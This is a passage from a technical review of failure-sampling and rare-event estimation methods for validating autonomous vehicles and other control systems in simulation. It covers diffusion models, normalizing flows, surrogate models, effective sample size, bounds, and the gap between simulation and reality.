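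The learned proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain Monte Carlo, with larger gains for rarer events. The headline figure of 10 to 300 times faster than real-world driving, per processor, also includes the simulator's speed. A factor of 20 is useful but far below the factor of 15,000 that a good mixture achieves in the two-corner example. A plausible reason is that the restrictions that keep the weights under control also keep the proposal close to ordinary traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues also point out that each dangerous scenario comes with its density under the traffic model, so engineers can rank scenarios by likelihood and fix the most likely ones first.

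### Diffusion models

*Diffusion-based Failure Sampling* (DiFS), by Delecki and colleagues, replaces the normal distributions with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. Training such a model starts by adding noise to each example in many small steps,

x_k = √(1 − β_k) x_{k−1} + √β_k z,

where z is standard normal noise and β_k is a small number set in advance. After enough steps, nothing recognisable remains. The network learns to undo one step at a time, so it can turn fresh noise into a new example. It can represent several separate failure modes without anyone saying how many there are.

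In DiFS, the examples are disturbance sequences, and the network also receives a number c, the robustness that the resulting run should have. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 sequences from the disturbance model, run the simulator and store each sequence with its robustness. Set the threshold at the median robustness, and train the network on the stored pairs.
2. Choose 10,000 values of c at random between the current threshold and failure, and generate a sequence for each.
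3. Run the simulator on these sequences and store them with the robustness they actually had.
4. Lower the threshold to the median robustness of the new runs, or to failure if the median is already past it.
5. Train the network on every stored pair below the threshold, including pairs from earlier rounds.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the threshold reaches failure.

In step 2, the network has to produce sequences for robustness values that are rare in its training data. If a sequence misses its target value, the simulator supplies the correct label, so the run is still a valid training example. Keeping data from earlier rounds makes better use of computationally demanding runs than the cross-entropy method does, because that method fits each proposal only to the latest round.

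If each round halved the remaining probability, the two-corner example would take 18 rounds. DiFS needed about 4. A version without the robustness input needed about 8 and did slightly worse on every measure. The network therefore extrapolates well beyond its data, which saves a lot of runs but may generate failures in the wrong proportions.

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five problems:

| Problem | Disturbances | Failure | Failure probability |
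|---|---|---|---|
| Two-corner example | 2 | Either corner | 3.64 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pendulum | 100 torques | Tilts more than 30 degrees | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Road intersection | 96 sensor errors | Two cars come too close | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lunar lander | 400 sensor errors | Lands outside the pad | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 1,200 sensor errors | Hits the ground | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The first probability is the exact value, because the printed one appears to contain an error. The others are plain Monte Carlo estimates.

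Every method had the same number of simulator runs, at most 100,000. For the lander, 100,000 plain runs would most likely contain no failures. The study reports the share of generated samples that fail, along with two scores that compare 1,000 generated samples with 1,000 true failures. Both scores use a sphere around each true failure, just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest neighbour among the other true failures. *Coverage* is the share of spheres that contain at least one generated sample. *Density* is the average number of spheres that a generated sample falls into, divided by five. A perfect sampler would score about 0.97 for coverage and 1 for density.

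| Problem | Method | Density | Coverage | Share of draws that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 0.65 | 0.88 | 67% |
| | Cross-entropy, two normals | – | – | 0% |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.11 | 0.03 | 91% |
| F-16 | DiFS | 0.89 | 0.98 | 69% |
| | Cross-entropy, two normals | 0.74 | 0.34 | 42% |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.16 | 0.002 | 41% |

These are averages over five repetitions. On the F-16, the failure shares of the two baselines vary so much that some repetitions must have worked well and others hardly at all. DiFS was consistent, though it took 7.6 hours against 40 minutes for cross-entropy. It also had the best density and coverage on the other three problems. Cross-entropy had coverage below 0.5 even on the two-corner example, where two normal distributions are the right number, so having enough components doesn't guarantee that they end up in different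 corners. (Adaptive stress testing aims for a single likely failure, so low coverage is to be expected.)

A principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which samples vary most, separated the generated pendulum failures into a group with steady positive torque and one with steady negative torque. The lander failures also split into two groups, each with constant errors in the measured position and orientation that make the lander drift to one side.

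### Does DiFS get the proportions right?

Density and coverage are good at detecting missing or unrealistic failures, but they barely change when the proportions are wrong. On the two-corner example, DiFS scored 0.998 for density and 0.84 for coverage. A sampler would get almost exactly these scores if it reproduced each corner perfectly but put 13% of its draws in one and 87% in the other, instead of half in each. DiFS may well have a different flaw, such as samples that bunch together within each corner, but the scores can't show which flaw it has.

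The algorithm also has no step that corrects the network if it starts to favour one part of the failure distribution. The cross-entropy method reweights its samples by p(x)/q(x) in every round, but DiFS uses the disturbance model only for its first batch and then trains on its own output. A simple test would be to count how many generated failures belong to each mode and compare each mode's share with its share of the true failures.

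An engineer can use DiFS to see how the lander fails, but DiFS doesn't estimate the failure probability. An importance sampling estimate needs the weight p(x)/q(x), and the density q(x) of a diffusion model is hard to compute because many noise paths lead to the same x. Delecki and colleagues mention the potential to compute likelihoods as one advantage of diffusion models, but they don't use it.

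### Failures for a given traffic situation

DiFS assumes that every run starts from the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction for a car crossing an intersection. Its network takes a second car's starting position and speed as extra input and generates sensor errors that could cause a collision from that state. The second car's behaviour is partly random, so the same sensor errors may cause a crash in one run and not in the next. The likelihood in Bayes' rule is then a probability between 0 and 1.

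They trained one network for each direction from which the second car can arrive. The tested car always comes from the south.

| Second car from | Plain Monte Carlo failures | Cross-entropy failures | Diffusion failures | Diffusion coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 0% | 21% | 0.80 |
| North | 0.076% | 1.3% | 0.48% | 0.90 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.69% | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.78 |

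The gain over plain Monte Carlo ranges from a factor of about 150,000 for the south to only 6 for the north, where training took 90 hours. In three of the four cases, at least 98% of the generated sequences were harmless. One likely reason is that training stops when the threshold stops falling, even if it is still above the collision level. The diffusion model nevertheless had better density and coverage than cross-entropy throughout. (The researchers set the sensor noise high enough to get a reasonable failure rate, so none of these rates describes a real car.)

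In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first tried a single network for all four directions. Failures from the north were so much more common that they soon dominated the training data, and the network overlooked failures from the other directions. Because the engineers knew the four categories in advance, they could train separate networks, but the same problem could occur between failure modes that nobody has labelled.

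### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow, like the ones in neural bridge sampling, also starts from noise, but it uses an invertible transformation, so its density is easy to compute. Gibson, Hoerger and Kroese (2023) train one directly on a smoothed failure distribution of the form used there, with β fixed at 100:

h(x) = p(x) exp(−100 max(r(x), 0)),

The flow generates a batch of sequences, and training adjusts the flow to reduce the average of log q(x) − log h(x) over the batch. Training requires a differentiable simulator but no examples of failures. The trained flow serves as an importance sampling proposal, so unlike DiFS it gives an estimate of p.

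The results look excellent if the computation used for training is left out. In one example with 88 random inputs, an average of simulated stock prices leads to an unusually high payoff with a probability of 0.0016. The trained flow estimated this probability from 10,000 draws with a relative error of 0.46%, and Gibson and colleagues report a variance about 2,100 times lower than that of plain Monte Carlo. But training took 100,000 batches. If each batch had 1,000 draws, as earlier in the same example, training used 100 million draws. Plain Monte Carlo with that many draws would have had a relative error of 0.25%.

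Training is worth the computation for much rarer events. Gibson and colleagues also simulated a randomly moving particle that has to pass through one of two slits and reach a screen, using up to 1,000 random inputs. The screen is ten standard deviations from the start, so the particle reaches it with probability at most 1.5 × 10⁻²³. Plain Monte Carlo has no practical chance of finding such a path. After training on 20 million draws, over 90% of the flow's paths succeeded.

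For this problem, though, they drew the initial noise from two normal distributions, one leaning towards each slit, because a flow has difficulty splitting one cloud of noise into two. Cross-entropy averages over the failure distribution, so it gives a very poor score to a proposal that leaves out a failure mode. Gibson and colleagues' training objective does little to correct such an omission, because it averages over the flow's own draws, which never visit a mode that the flow has missed. In the two-corner example, a flow that matched one corner perfectly would be only ln 2, or 0.69, away from the best possible score under this objective, with no gradient towards the other corner.

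### Choosing disturbances step by step

The proposals so far generate a whole disturbance sequence before the run starts. A state-dependent proposal instead chooses each disturbance after seeing the current state of the simulation. Let V(s) be the probability of failing from state s onwards. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the failure distribution is the same as drawing each disturbance x_t from

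q(x_t | s_t) = p(x_t) V(s_{t+1}) / V(s_t),

where s_{t+1} is the state that x_t leads to. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios V(s_t)/V(s_{t+1}). Neighbouring terms cancel, and since V is 1 once the system has failed, what remains is V(s₁), the failure probability p. This is the zero-variance proposal again, written one step at a time.

V is unknown, so one trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. Anthony Corso's thesis and the 2024 crosswalk study by Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer use proposals of this kind. For the crosswalk, the network has to produce a distribution over five numbers at a time instead of several hundred at once. Such a proposal can also cover several failure modes with simple distributions. For example, if the network pushes a pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans, a normal distribution at each step is enough to produce falls to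 both the left and the right.

The state must contain everything that affects the rest of the run, including the controller's memory. Small errors at each step also compound over the run. If the network's choice at each of 100 steps adds an independent relative variance of 1% to the weight, the weight for the whole run has a relative variance of 1.01¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 1.7, and about 170 runs are enough for a 10% error. With 5% per step, the relative variance is about 130, and the same precision takes about 13,000 runs.

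### Modelling the failure boundary

All these methods need tens of thousands of runs or more. When only a few hundred are affordable, one can turn to a surrogate. In Bayesian Safety Validation, Moss and colleagues use their Gaussian process to choose three new inputs per round:

1. The input where the surrogate is most uncertain, with a preference for inputs that are likely in operation.
2. An input on the predicted boundary between safe and failing inputs, where the predicted chance of failure is one half.
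3. A random draw from the predicted failure distribution.

The preference for likely inputs fades over the rounds, so the search eventually explores the whole space. At the end, the method evaluates the surrogate on a 500-by-500 grid and adds up the operational probability of the points where the surrogate predicts failure.

On three test problems with two inputs and known answers, the error after 999 runs was between 0.1% and 0.7%, compared with 5% to 26% for surrogates fitted to uniformly random inputs. Moss and colleagues also tried each rule alone on a problem with two separate failure regions, using only 90 runs. The boundary rule was off by 94% because it tends to refine the first region it finds. All three rules together were off by 3.6%, and 30% of their runs were failures. The uncertainty rule alone was nearly as accurate, with an error of 4.4%, but only 4% of its runs were failures.

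They then tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images, intended for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The inputs are the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a failure is a missed runway. Of 999 simulated images, 571 were failures, compared with the 6 or so that plain Monte Carlo would have found. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, and it settled after about 400 images, but there is no reference value to compare it with. Because a surrogate can settle on a wrong answer, it would have been worth checking the estimate with plain Monte Carlo, which would need around 17,000 images for a 10% error. Xwing, the company behind the aircraft, was using the method to supplement its certification work with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

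The two inputs cover only a small part of what varies during a landing. Moss and colleagues suggest adding weather, time of day and roll angle, but the grid would be impractical because four inputs at the same resolution need 62.5 billion points. The computation needed to fit the Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of runs.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) takes a large sample from the disturbance model instead of using a grid, weights each point by its predicted chance of failure, and smooths the weighted points into a proposal. A share η of each new batch comes from the disturbance model itself, which protects against failure regions that the surrogate has missed. This share shrinks slowly enough that, with unlimited runs, the method is sure to explore everywhere. With a few hundred runs,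 the protection is weak, because finding a missed region with a probability of 10⁻⁵ takes at least 100,000 draws from the disturbance model on average.

They estimate p as the sum of two averages:

p̂ = average of 1[surrogate predicts failure] w(x) over many surrogate evaluations + average of (1[x causes failure] − 1[surrogate predicts failure]) w(x) over the real runs.

The second average is meant to remove the surrogate's errors. But a Gaussian process fitted without noise passes exactly through its training points, so the runs it was trained on contribute zero to this average. As the algorithm is written, only the latest batch of five runs can contribute anything. The correction would work only if some real runs were kept out of the surrogate's training data.

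The accuracy in the tests must therefore come almost entirely from the surrogate, which worked very well there. For a steel shaft with five random inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, Renganathan and Booth got close to the reference value with fewer than 100 runs. Their test functions are formulas that are quick to evaluate, mostly smooth, and have two to five inputs. They acknowledge that both the Gaussian process and the smoothing step scale poorly with the number of inputs, and that sudden jumps in the system's response could slow convergence. A driving simulation with hundreds of disturbances and a controller that switches between rules has both problems. To use a surrogate there, an engineer would have to describe each scenario with a few numbers, such as the second car's speed and distance, and the estimate would cover only the failures that those numbers can describe.

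## What can make an estimated failure probability wrong

An estimated failure probability usually comes with a relative error, such as the 10% in many of the examples so far. This error describes how much the estimate would vary between repeated sampling runs. It leaves out failures that the sampler had almost no chance of reaching, mistakes in the disturbance model, and differences between the simulator and the real system. Any of these can change the estimate by much more than 10%.

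### A sample that misses half the failures

Suppose an engineer working on the two-corner example has found the failure at (3, 3) but doesn't know about the left corner. The engineer uses a standard normal distribution centred on (3, 3) as the proposal and takes 10,000 draws, of which about 2,500 fail. The importance sampling estimate is about 1.82 × 10⁻⁶, half the true value, even though the relative standard error calculated from the draws is 4%.

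Nothing in the sample reveals the mistake, because a draw from this proposal lands in the left corner only about once in 2 billion tries. The estimator is still unbiased. A draw from the left corner has an average weight of about 3,700, so a single one among the 10,000 draws would raise the estimate to about 0.37. This happens in roughly one out of 200,000 repetitions of the experiment, just often enough to make the average over all repetitions correct. An engineer who runs the experiment once will almost certainly get an estimate that is half the true probability.

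### Effective sample size

A common check on an importance sample is its *effective sample size*,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where the sums run over the failing draws. It is supposed to be the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative as the weighted ones. As *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes, it ranges from 1, when one draw has all the weight, to N, when all N draws have the same weight. A low value warns that a few draws dominate the estimate.

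These are the expected results for three proposals in the two-corner example, with 10,000 draws each:

| Proposal | Failing draws | Effective sample size | Relative error from the sample | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal, at (3, 3) | 2,500 | 520 | 4% | Half the true value |
| Two normals, at (3, 3) and (−3, 3) | 2,500 | 520 | 4% | Correct |
| Exact failure distribution of the right corner | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% | Half the true value |

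The single normal and the pair of normals have the same effective sample size, although only the pair covers both corners. Exact draws from the right corner have the highest possible effective sample size and still miss half of the failure probability. The squared relative error in the table equals 1/ESS − 1/N, so the effective sample size tells the engineer nothing more than the relative error does. Both measure how even the weights are among the failures in the sample.

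Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, found the same failure to detect missing modes in a problem with 16 dimensions and eight separate modes. A sampler that reproduced one mode exactly had an effective sample size of about 99% of the maximum while missing 87% of the probability. Xu also trained normalizing flows on their own draws, much as Gibson and colleagues do. Flows that covered two of the eight modes had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% of the maximum while missing 78% to 87% of the probability.

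The effective sample size formula is only a rule of thumb, even when the samples cover every mode. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) retrace its derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* and find so many assumptions and approximations that they doubt it reasonably approximates the intended quantity.

Other checks on the weights can also miss an entire mode. One fits a curve to the largest weights and flags a tail that is too heavy. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) gives the example of a target with 80% of its probability in one mode and 20% in another. A sampler that matches only one of the modes has constant weights, so it gets the best possible score.

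*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) evaluates the proposals instead of the draws. When a method adapts many proposals at once, several can drift to the same place. The paper's *effective number of proposals* detects this redundancy, which the effective sample size does not, so an engineer can move the redundant proposals elsewhere. But well-separated proposals can still all be far from a particular failure mode.

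### Why the error usually makes a system look safer

Each draw adds zero or a positive amount to the estimate. A failure region with no draws in it adds zero, so missing it can only make the estimate too low.

In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) analyse a system with one standard normal input that fails when x ≥ γ or x ≤ −kγ, for some k between 0 and 3. The proposal is a normal distribution centred on γ. They prove that the true relative error grows exponentially with γ. But unless the number of draws also grows exponentially, the sample will very likely give an estimate close to the probability of the right tail alone, and a small estimated relative error.

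The failures missing from a sample can be much more probable than the failures in it. If γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the system fails above 4 or below −3, and the lower tail contains 98% of the failure probability. An engineer who took 10,000 draws from a normal distribution centred on 4 would underestimate the failure probability by a factor of 44 but calculate a relative error of about 2%.

Arief and colleagues also saw this when an algorithm chose the proposals. On a problem with two inputs and two important failure regions, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one region. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, even though the reported relative errors were below 5% for most settings. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low, while cross-entropy with two normal distributions did well. On another problem, where the failure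 region is everything outside a five-dimensional ball, even 75 normal distributions gave estimates that were too low, because the most likely failures form a whole sphere.

So if two of these methods disagree, the higher estimate is usually more believable. Arief and colleagues apply this reasoning to a driving example where they don't know the exact crash probability. Two methods that are more flexible than splitting and single-normal cross-entropy gave higher estimates, which suggests that the lower estimates had missed some crashes. The exception is an estimate that is high because one draw has a huge weight, which does show up in the effective sample size.

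According to Xu's analysis, if a sampler reaches only some of the modes, its importance sampling estimate is unbiased for the probability of those modes. Subtracting that estimate from a correct one obtained by another method therefore gives the probability that the sampler missed. The other method has to be accurate, though. In Xu's tests, a reference method with too small a budget often gave a lower estimate than the sampler, so the comparison indicated that nothing was missing.

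### Searching for more failure modes

One remedy is to find every failure mode and put a proposal distribution on each. Arief and colleagues divide the failures into regions and centre a normal distribution on the most likely failure in each. For normal disturbances and failure regions of a suitable shape, they prove that the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows only like a power of log(1/p), instead of like 1/p, as the failure probability p shrinks. Leaving out one of the centres can invalidate this guarantee.

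Xu's check searches directly for the missing centres. It runs many searches that climb from widely scattered points to peaks of the target density, and estimates the probability around each peak from its height and curvature. It compares these probabilities with the share of the sampler's draws near each peak. On three kinds of test problem with known answers, the check could estimate the missing probability to within 0.001, using about 3% of the computation needed to train the sampler. Adapting it to failures would take some work, because the peaks of a failure distribution often lie on the edge between safe and failing inputs, where the curvature formula doesn't apply.

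The check can also miss modes. If one search reaches a given mode with probability a, R independent searches all miss it with probability (1 − a)ᴿ. With a = 1%, 100 searches miss the mode 37% of the time. Xu tries to detect missed modes by checking whether the full set of searches finds more modes than a quarter of the searches would. Of 60 estimates, 16 passed this test, and 15 of those were accurate to within 0.01. For the other estimate, the full set and the quarter had found the same four of the eight modes, and the estimate was off by 0.29.

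A sampler can miss a failure mode however long it searches. Xu proves that for any finite number of evaluations, there are two target distributions that look practically the same at every tested point, yet the sampler has missed almost none of the probability in one and almost all of it in the other. Ruling out a missed failure mode therefore requires either an assumption about the system or random draws from the disturbance model.

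### Bounds from a finite number of runs

The simplest protection against missed modes is to mix in draws from the disturbance model, as Renganathan and Booth do. If a share α comes from the learned distribution s(x) and the rest from p(x), the proposal is

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x),

and no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). In the two-corner example with α = 0.5, the largest possible weight is 2, so one draw from the left corner would add at most 0.0002 to an estimate based on 10,000 draws, instead of 0.37.

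This makes the estimate more stable but barely helps find the left corner. Half of the 10,000 draws come from the disturbance model, and the chance that at least one lands there is about 0.9%. If none does, the rule of three limits the probability of failures outside the right corner to 3/5,000, which is 165 times the true failure probability.

Because the weights have a known maximum, an engineer can also compute an upper bound on p that holds for any finite number of runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one. A viable initial set is a set of starting states from which a controller meets its specification. Engineers often calculate such a set from a simplified model, and Dietrich and colleagues estimate how often a more realistic simulation fails from inside it. Let Z be the weight of a draw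 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, with sample mean Z̄ and sample variance V. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)).

(The theorem as printed has the last term inside the square root, but the proof puts it outside.)

The bound's last term keeps it valid even if the learned distribution misses a failure mode. At 95% confidence, this term is at least 8.6/N for any proposal, and 17.2/N for α = 0.5. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁵ with α = 0.5 would therefore take at least 1.7 million runs, compared with 300,000 failure-free runs of plain Monte Carlo. So importance sampling doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to rule out unknown failures with this bound.

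Importance sampling helps when there are enough runs for plain Monte Carlo to find many failures. The variance term can then be much smaller than with plain Monte Carlo, and the bound approaches the true value faster. Dietrich and colleagues tested two systems under these conditions. One was a car that has to brake behind another. They computed the viable set for braking at 8 metres per second squared and then simulated braking at only 3, which produced crashes from 0.8% of the starting states. The other was a quadrotor that has to stay within a range of heights. For the quadrotor, with a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, the bound was 0.0138 with importance sampling and 0.0143 with plain Monte Carlo, while the reference value was about 0.0137.

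The guarantee assumes that the draws are independent, that the engineer can compute the densities of both distributions, and that the simulator classifies every run correctly. The engineer also has to fix the proposal before taking the final sample.

### Bounds from the shape of the failure region

Arief and colleagues get much tighter bounds by assuming *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if a disturbance x causes a failure, so does every x′ that is at least as large in each coordinate. A safe run at x then shows that the whole rectangle between x and the origin is safe.

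The two-corner example has this property if distance from the origin counts as "more extreme" in each quadrant. Safe runs at (2.9, 10) and (10, 2.9) rule out failures in the upper right quadrant except where both inputs exceed 2.9 or one exceeds 10. Two more runs do the same for the upper left, and runs at (10, −10) and (−10, −10) cover the lower half of the plane. The remaining region has a probability of 7.0 × 10⁻⁶, just under twice the true failure probability. Six simulator runs give this bound, while the rule of three would need about 430,000 clean runs for the same bound. The bound from the six runs is also certain if the assumption is true.

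With more inputs, the rectangles form a rough staircase that is hard to sample from efficiently. Arief and colleagues therefore proceed in stages:

1. Collect safe and failing runs with any rare-event method, such as cross-entropy.
2. Train a neural network to separate them.
3. Make the network more cautious until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles.
4. Find the most likely failure in each part of the remaining region, using an exact optimisation method that works for this type of network.
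5. Put a normal distribution on each of these points and use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the region.

Step 5 needs no simulator runs, because the network defines the region. The result is an upper bound on the failure probability, up to a chosen tolerance and with a chosen confidence. A poor network makes the bound looser but not wrong. In the problem where single-normal cross-entropy gave an estimate 50% too low, the method used that faulty sample for step 1 and still produced a valid bound.

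In a driving example from Arief and colleagues, a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model follows a car whose driver changes the throttle at random 15 times in a minute. They calculate that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸, while plain Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months.

The crash region is plausibly monotone here, since harder braking by the car in front makes a crash more likely. To check, Arief and colleagues plotted crashes for pairs of the first five inputs with the others held constant, and every plot looked monotone. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it for all 15 inputs. The assumption would probably fail at a crosswalk, because a pedestrian who speeds up a little may step in front of the car but may get across before it arrives by speeding up more.

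### A wrong disturbance model

All of these guarantees take the disturbance model as correct. Delecki and colleagues write that engineers typically design it from real-world data or expert knowledge. Both are most reliable for ordinary conditions, but rare failures depend on the tails. The two-corner example shows how much a modest error can matter:

| Disturbance model | Failure probability | Compared with the original |
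|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard deviation 1 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Standard deviation 0.9 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation 1.1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 |
| Standard deviation 1, heavier tails | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 19 |
| Standard deviation 1, correlation 0.5 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 22 |

The heavier-tailed distribution is a Student's t with five degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same variance as the normal. Misjudging the standard deviation by 10% changes the estimate by a factor of 5 to 10. Ignoring a moderate correlation changes it even more, which is a concern for models that draw every sensor error independently. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the assumed and real distributions could lead to overconfidence in a system.

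An engineer can often find out how sensitive an estimate is without running the simulator again. The trajectory depends only on x, so a failing sequence still fails under a new model m(x), but it now has a different density. The new failure probability is

p × E[m(x)/p(x) | failure],

which is the old probability times the average density ratio over the failures already collected. In the two-corner example, 100 failures in the right proportions are enough to estimate the factor of 5.6 to within about 3%.

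Reweighting works poorly when many inputs change at once. If an engineer raised the standard deviation of all 600 crosswalk disturbances by 10%, the density ratios would vary so much that reducing the error to 10% would take roughly 75 million failures. A 1% increase would cause no difficulty. Reweighting also misses failures that were nearly impossible under the old model but are common under the new one, because the old sample doesn't contain them.

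When the right model is unknown, one can look for the highest failure probability over a set of plausible models. Dawson and Fan suggest extending their failure search this way because the disturbance distribution may be uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) does something similar for a safety filter, which checks a planned motion during operation. Its set contains every distribution within a distance β of the original, where distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

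Searching through all these distributions is impractical, but there is a simple upper bound. Suppose that moving a disturbance by one unit changes the robustness by at most L. If the new model moves every disturbance by at most β, only runs with an original robustness of Lβ or less can become failures. The worst-case failure probability is therefore at most

P(r(x) ≤ Lβ), with x drawn from the original model.

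In the two-corner example, L is 1. For β = 0.3, the bound is the probability that |x₁| and x₂ are both at least 2.7. This probability is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, 6.6 times the original failure probability, because the engineer is counting near misses as failures. For a real system, L is usually unknown and has to come from analysis or data. It may be infinite, as with a driving rule that does not respond to a pedestrian until the pedestrian steps into the road.

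A simpler option is to choose a pessimistic model, as Warner and colleagues did with sensor noise for the commercial truck. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability only if the extra noise never prevents a crash, as it could by making a cautious planner slow down earlier.

Pessimism also changes which failures look important. Suppose one failure occurs when an input exceeds 3 standard deviations and another when a different input exceeds 5. Raising both standard deviations by 10% makes the common failure 2.4 times as likely and the rare one 9.6 times as likely. A pessimistic model can therefore be suitable for testing whether a system meets a target, but misleading for deciding what to fix first.

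### From the simulator to the road

Even with the right disturbance model, an estimated failure probability is for the simulated system, and the real system's may differ. Dawson and Fan note that their method finds only failures that the simulator models. A formal guarantee is also limited to what was modeled. For example, the formally verified MountainCar controller could fail once the car's starting velocity varied.

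Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that try to measure or reduce the difference between simulated and real driving. They explain that a simulator that is too benign hides real failures and creates false confidence, while one with unrealistic problems produces false alarms and leads engineers to look for faults that don't exist. Of the 235 studies, 107 compared sensor data or perception, such as how accurately a detector recognises objects. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as crashes or near misses.

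*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports both kinds of error. The experimenters built a small-scale car that follows a lane and avoids obstacles, and a simulation of the rooms it drove in. They tested a neural network that steers directly from camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles with lidar and then plans a path. The car failed if it collided with something or left the lane.

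| System and course | Failures, real car | Failures, simulation | Failures, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
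| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the simulation made the better system look worse. When the experimenters gave the modular system the true obstacle positions, it drove without failures both in simulation and in reality, so its real failures came from perception errors that the simulation didn't reproduce. The mixed-reality tests, which used the real car and added virtual objects to the data from its real sensors, matched the real failure counts in every case. Although there were few runs, the differences between simulation and reality were large.

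*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car turning right at an intersection while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe, meaning that the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre. Seven of the tests were then repeated on a track in California with a real, full-size car and a pedestrian dummy.

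Eight track runs used the two tests that had been unsafe in simulation, and five of them were unsafe, including one collision. Fifteen runs used tests that had been safe in simulation, and 14 of them were safe. In the exception, the dummy came within 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Results could also vary widely between runs of the same test. In one case, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation came from the track equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand.

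This looks like good agreement, and for finding failures it is. For estimating a failure probability, however, the safe runs matter more. Let a be the probability that a simulated failure also fails in reality, and b the probability that a simulated safe run does. Then

p_real = a p_sim + b (1 − p_sim).

With a = 5/8, b = 1/15 and p_sim = 0.02, the real failure probability would be about 8%, four times the simulated one, and most of it would come from tests that were safe in simulation. This isn't a fair estimate for the car, because the researchers chose several of the safe tests for being close to unsafe ones, and b depends on a single run. But it shows that checking whether simulated failures are real can't validate a simulated failure rate, because that check determines only a.

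The problem gets worse as failures get rarer. Suppose p_sim is 10⁻⁵ and every simulated failure is real. If b, the fraction of safe simulations that would have failed in reality, is only one in 10,000, the true failure probability is 11 times the estimate. Showing with 95% confidence that b is below 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 real runs without a failure, which is the kind of testing simulation was supposed to replace.

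A simulator may still be good enough to compare two systems or to show which situations are difficult. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a driving benchmark in the CARLA simulator, makes only this kind of claim and doesn't argue that its results transfer directly to real roads. It pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so that any difference in performance comes from the unusual element. The small-scale car shows that even comparisons can be wrong if the simulator puts one of the systems at a disadvantage.

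Regulators face the same question when a manufacturer submits simulation results. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426), manufacturers can use simulation as evidence if they show that their simulation tools are credible, partly by validating them against physical tests. Such tests can show that a simulated car brakes and steers like the real one, but there are usually far too few of them to confirm a failure rate of one in 100,000.

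Sinha and colleagues call for regulators and industry to standardise the conditions a system has to operate in. Without a shared disturbance model, two manufacturers could report very different failure probabilities for equally safe cars. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend stating which parts of a test were real and which were simulated, and judging the evidence against the specific claim it supports. For a simulated failure rate, that would mean naming the disturbance model and the simulator version, and giving separate evidence about failures the simulator can't produce.

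## How adversarial search compares

Much of an engineer's daily work is finding crashes and fixing their causes, and an engineer can use adversarial search to look for failures directly. This usually takes far fewer runs than estimating the failure probability p, and the simplest form needs no disturbance model. Adversarial search produces failing runs but doesn't estimate how often they would occur in operation, which regulators may want to know.

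### Minimising robustness

A robustness value turns falsification into an optimisation problem:

minimise r(x) over disturbance sequences x, and stop once r(x) reaches the failure threshold.

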